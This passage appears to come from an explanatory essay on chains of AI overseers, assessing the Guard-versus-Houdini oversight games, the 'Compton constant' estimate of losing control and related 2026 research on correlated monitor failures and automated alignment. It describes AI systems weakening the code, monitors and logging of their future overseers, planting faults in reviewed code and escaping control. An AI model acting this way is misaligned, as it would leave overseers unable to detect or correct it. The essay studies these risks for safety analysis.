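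Backup overseers help only if they catch what the first overseer missed. Two Guards that each miss 24% of attacks would together miss about 6% if their failures were independent, but still 24% if they missed the same attacks. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) draws on engineering research showing that separately written versions of a program fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. It argues that the problem is worse for AI systems built on the same underlying model, because they share components from the start.

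A more serious problem for chains is that one step can change the odds of the next. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) considers AI systems that contribute to the code, monitors and logging systems that later oversee AI. Such a system could weaken its future overseers. In a chain, a Houdini that appeared to lose one game might already have influenced the next. Odds measured in separate games between ready-made models can't include that effect.

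### What does winning one game prove?

The model also assumes that once a Guard wins, the Houdini becomes a trustworthy Guard, but a win in these games gives no reason to expect this. In Backdoor Code, the Guard wins by catching the Houdini planting a fault, which is a good reason not to trust the Houdini with the next review. In Debate, a win shows only that the Guard reached the correct verdict on one question.

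The formula assumes that whatever happens between the steps, presumably training that makes the defeated model safe, always works. In the 400-point example, two steps succeed 57.7% of the time, compared with 50% for one step. If the training works less than about 87% of the time, the two-step chain is worse than a single step. At 90%, it is better by only about two percentage points.

A reader of the forum summary asked whether Debate is limited by the judge model's own alignment and resistance to deception. The Guard ratings account for resistance to deception, at least against prompted opponents, but not for alignment, because every Guard in the games was trying to do its job.

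Researchers have since tested something close to a real link in the chain. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The result nearly matched the released model, which had Anthropic's full training and scores 72% on the alignment measure of Petri, an automated audit. This is encouraging evidence that a weaker model can do the training step. However, the methods need benchmarks to improve against, and there may be none for failures that are new or were too minor to matter in weaker models. According to the same study, alignment may also improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

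*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that AI-run alignment research could contain systematic errors that nobody detects, or treat correlated results as independent evidence. Either could make a safety assessment too optimistic and lead developers to deploy a misaligned system. In a chain, this would mean mistakenly promoting a Houdini, which would then oversee everything that follows.

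Small errors could also build up even if no single step looks bad. *SAHOO* (2026), a method for monitoring systems that repeatedly improve themselves, therefore compares each version with the original model instead of the one before it. Developers of a chain could do the same, though comparing a model with a much weaker one may not reveal what the stronger model has learned to hide.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) objects more broadly that no general method can determine in advance whether a self-modifying overseer's verdicts will still hold after its next modification, so certifying each stage never gives a lasting guarantee. This counts against promises of certainty, but less against Engels and colleagues, who claim only a probability. A method can also fail on some conceivable systems yet work on the ones that developers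 build.

People who favour chains also expect the first step to be manageable. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a forum post, argues that AI systems about as capable as people could start by building a slightly more capable successor that can still be trusted, which is much like the problem people face now. *alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this to planning a moon landing with wooden rockets and being reassured by a switch from maple to oak. The formula partly supports both arguments, because a small first step has better odds, but those odds don't show that the whole chain is likely to succeed.

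### A number for the risk of losing control

Engels and colleagues hope that calculations like these, applied to more realistic games, will provide an estimate of the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. They call this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have approved the first nuclear test after estimating the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. (They give Compton's limit as 3 in 100,000. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gives slightly less than one in three million, about ninety times lower.)

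Engels and colleagues argue for putting a number on the risk partly because other dangerous technologies already have numerical limits. They cite American safety limits of one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for civilian aircraft and one case of core damage per 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor. Guarantees about chains of overseers have mostly been qualitative. Experts' estimates of the risk also vary enormously, from negligible, according to Yann LeCun, to between 10% and 20%, according to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Max Tegmark, a co-author of the paper, told The Guardian that an estimate agreed by several companies would create the "political will" for global safety rules.

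A number would also show how risk builds up when developers repeat the process. If each chain fails with probability p, any failure is permanent, and a new chain runs at intervals of length τ, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p).

With one chain a year, that is about 6.6 years if p is 10%, and under four months if p is 90%.

Tegmark told The Guardian that calculations like Compton's had given a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The article doesn't explain the figure, but it matches the failure rates for Backdoor Code and Wargames at a gap of 400 Arena points. If that is where it comes from, it is far too uncertain to guide policy. The figure would be 48% for Debate, and it would change again with a different gap. Nobody knows how many Arena points separate today's overseers from a superintelligence,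 or whether the scale extends that far, since the scale depends on people being able to tell which of two answers is better.

Each game measures how often oversight fails when the other side is trying to defeat it. Even a perfect estimate of that rate would not give the overall risk, which also depends on how likely a system is to try. If there were a 20% chance that a system would try to escape, and oversight failed in 90% of such cases, the risk from that route would be 18%. Other safeguards could lower the total risk, but it would be higher if people also removed the oversight to save money or released a dangerous system on purpose.

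The framework is more useful for comparing forms of oversight. It also leaves out time. EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* accounts for time with a quantitative model of the race between oversight and AI capability, which the group presents as a proof of concept, not yet a working early-warning system. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* instead adjusts how cautious a system must be so that violations stay below a chosen rate. Developers can calibrate this way only for failures they can observe, and they may not get a second chance after a permanent loss of control.
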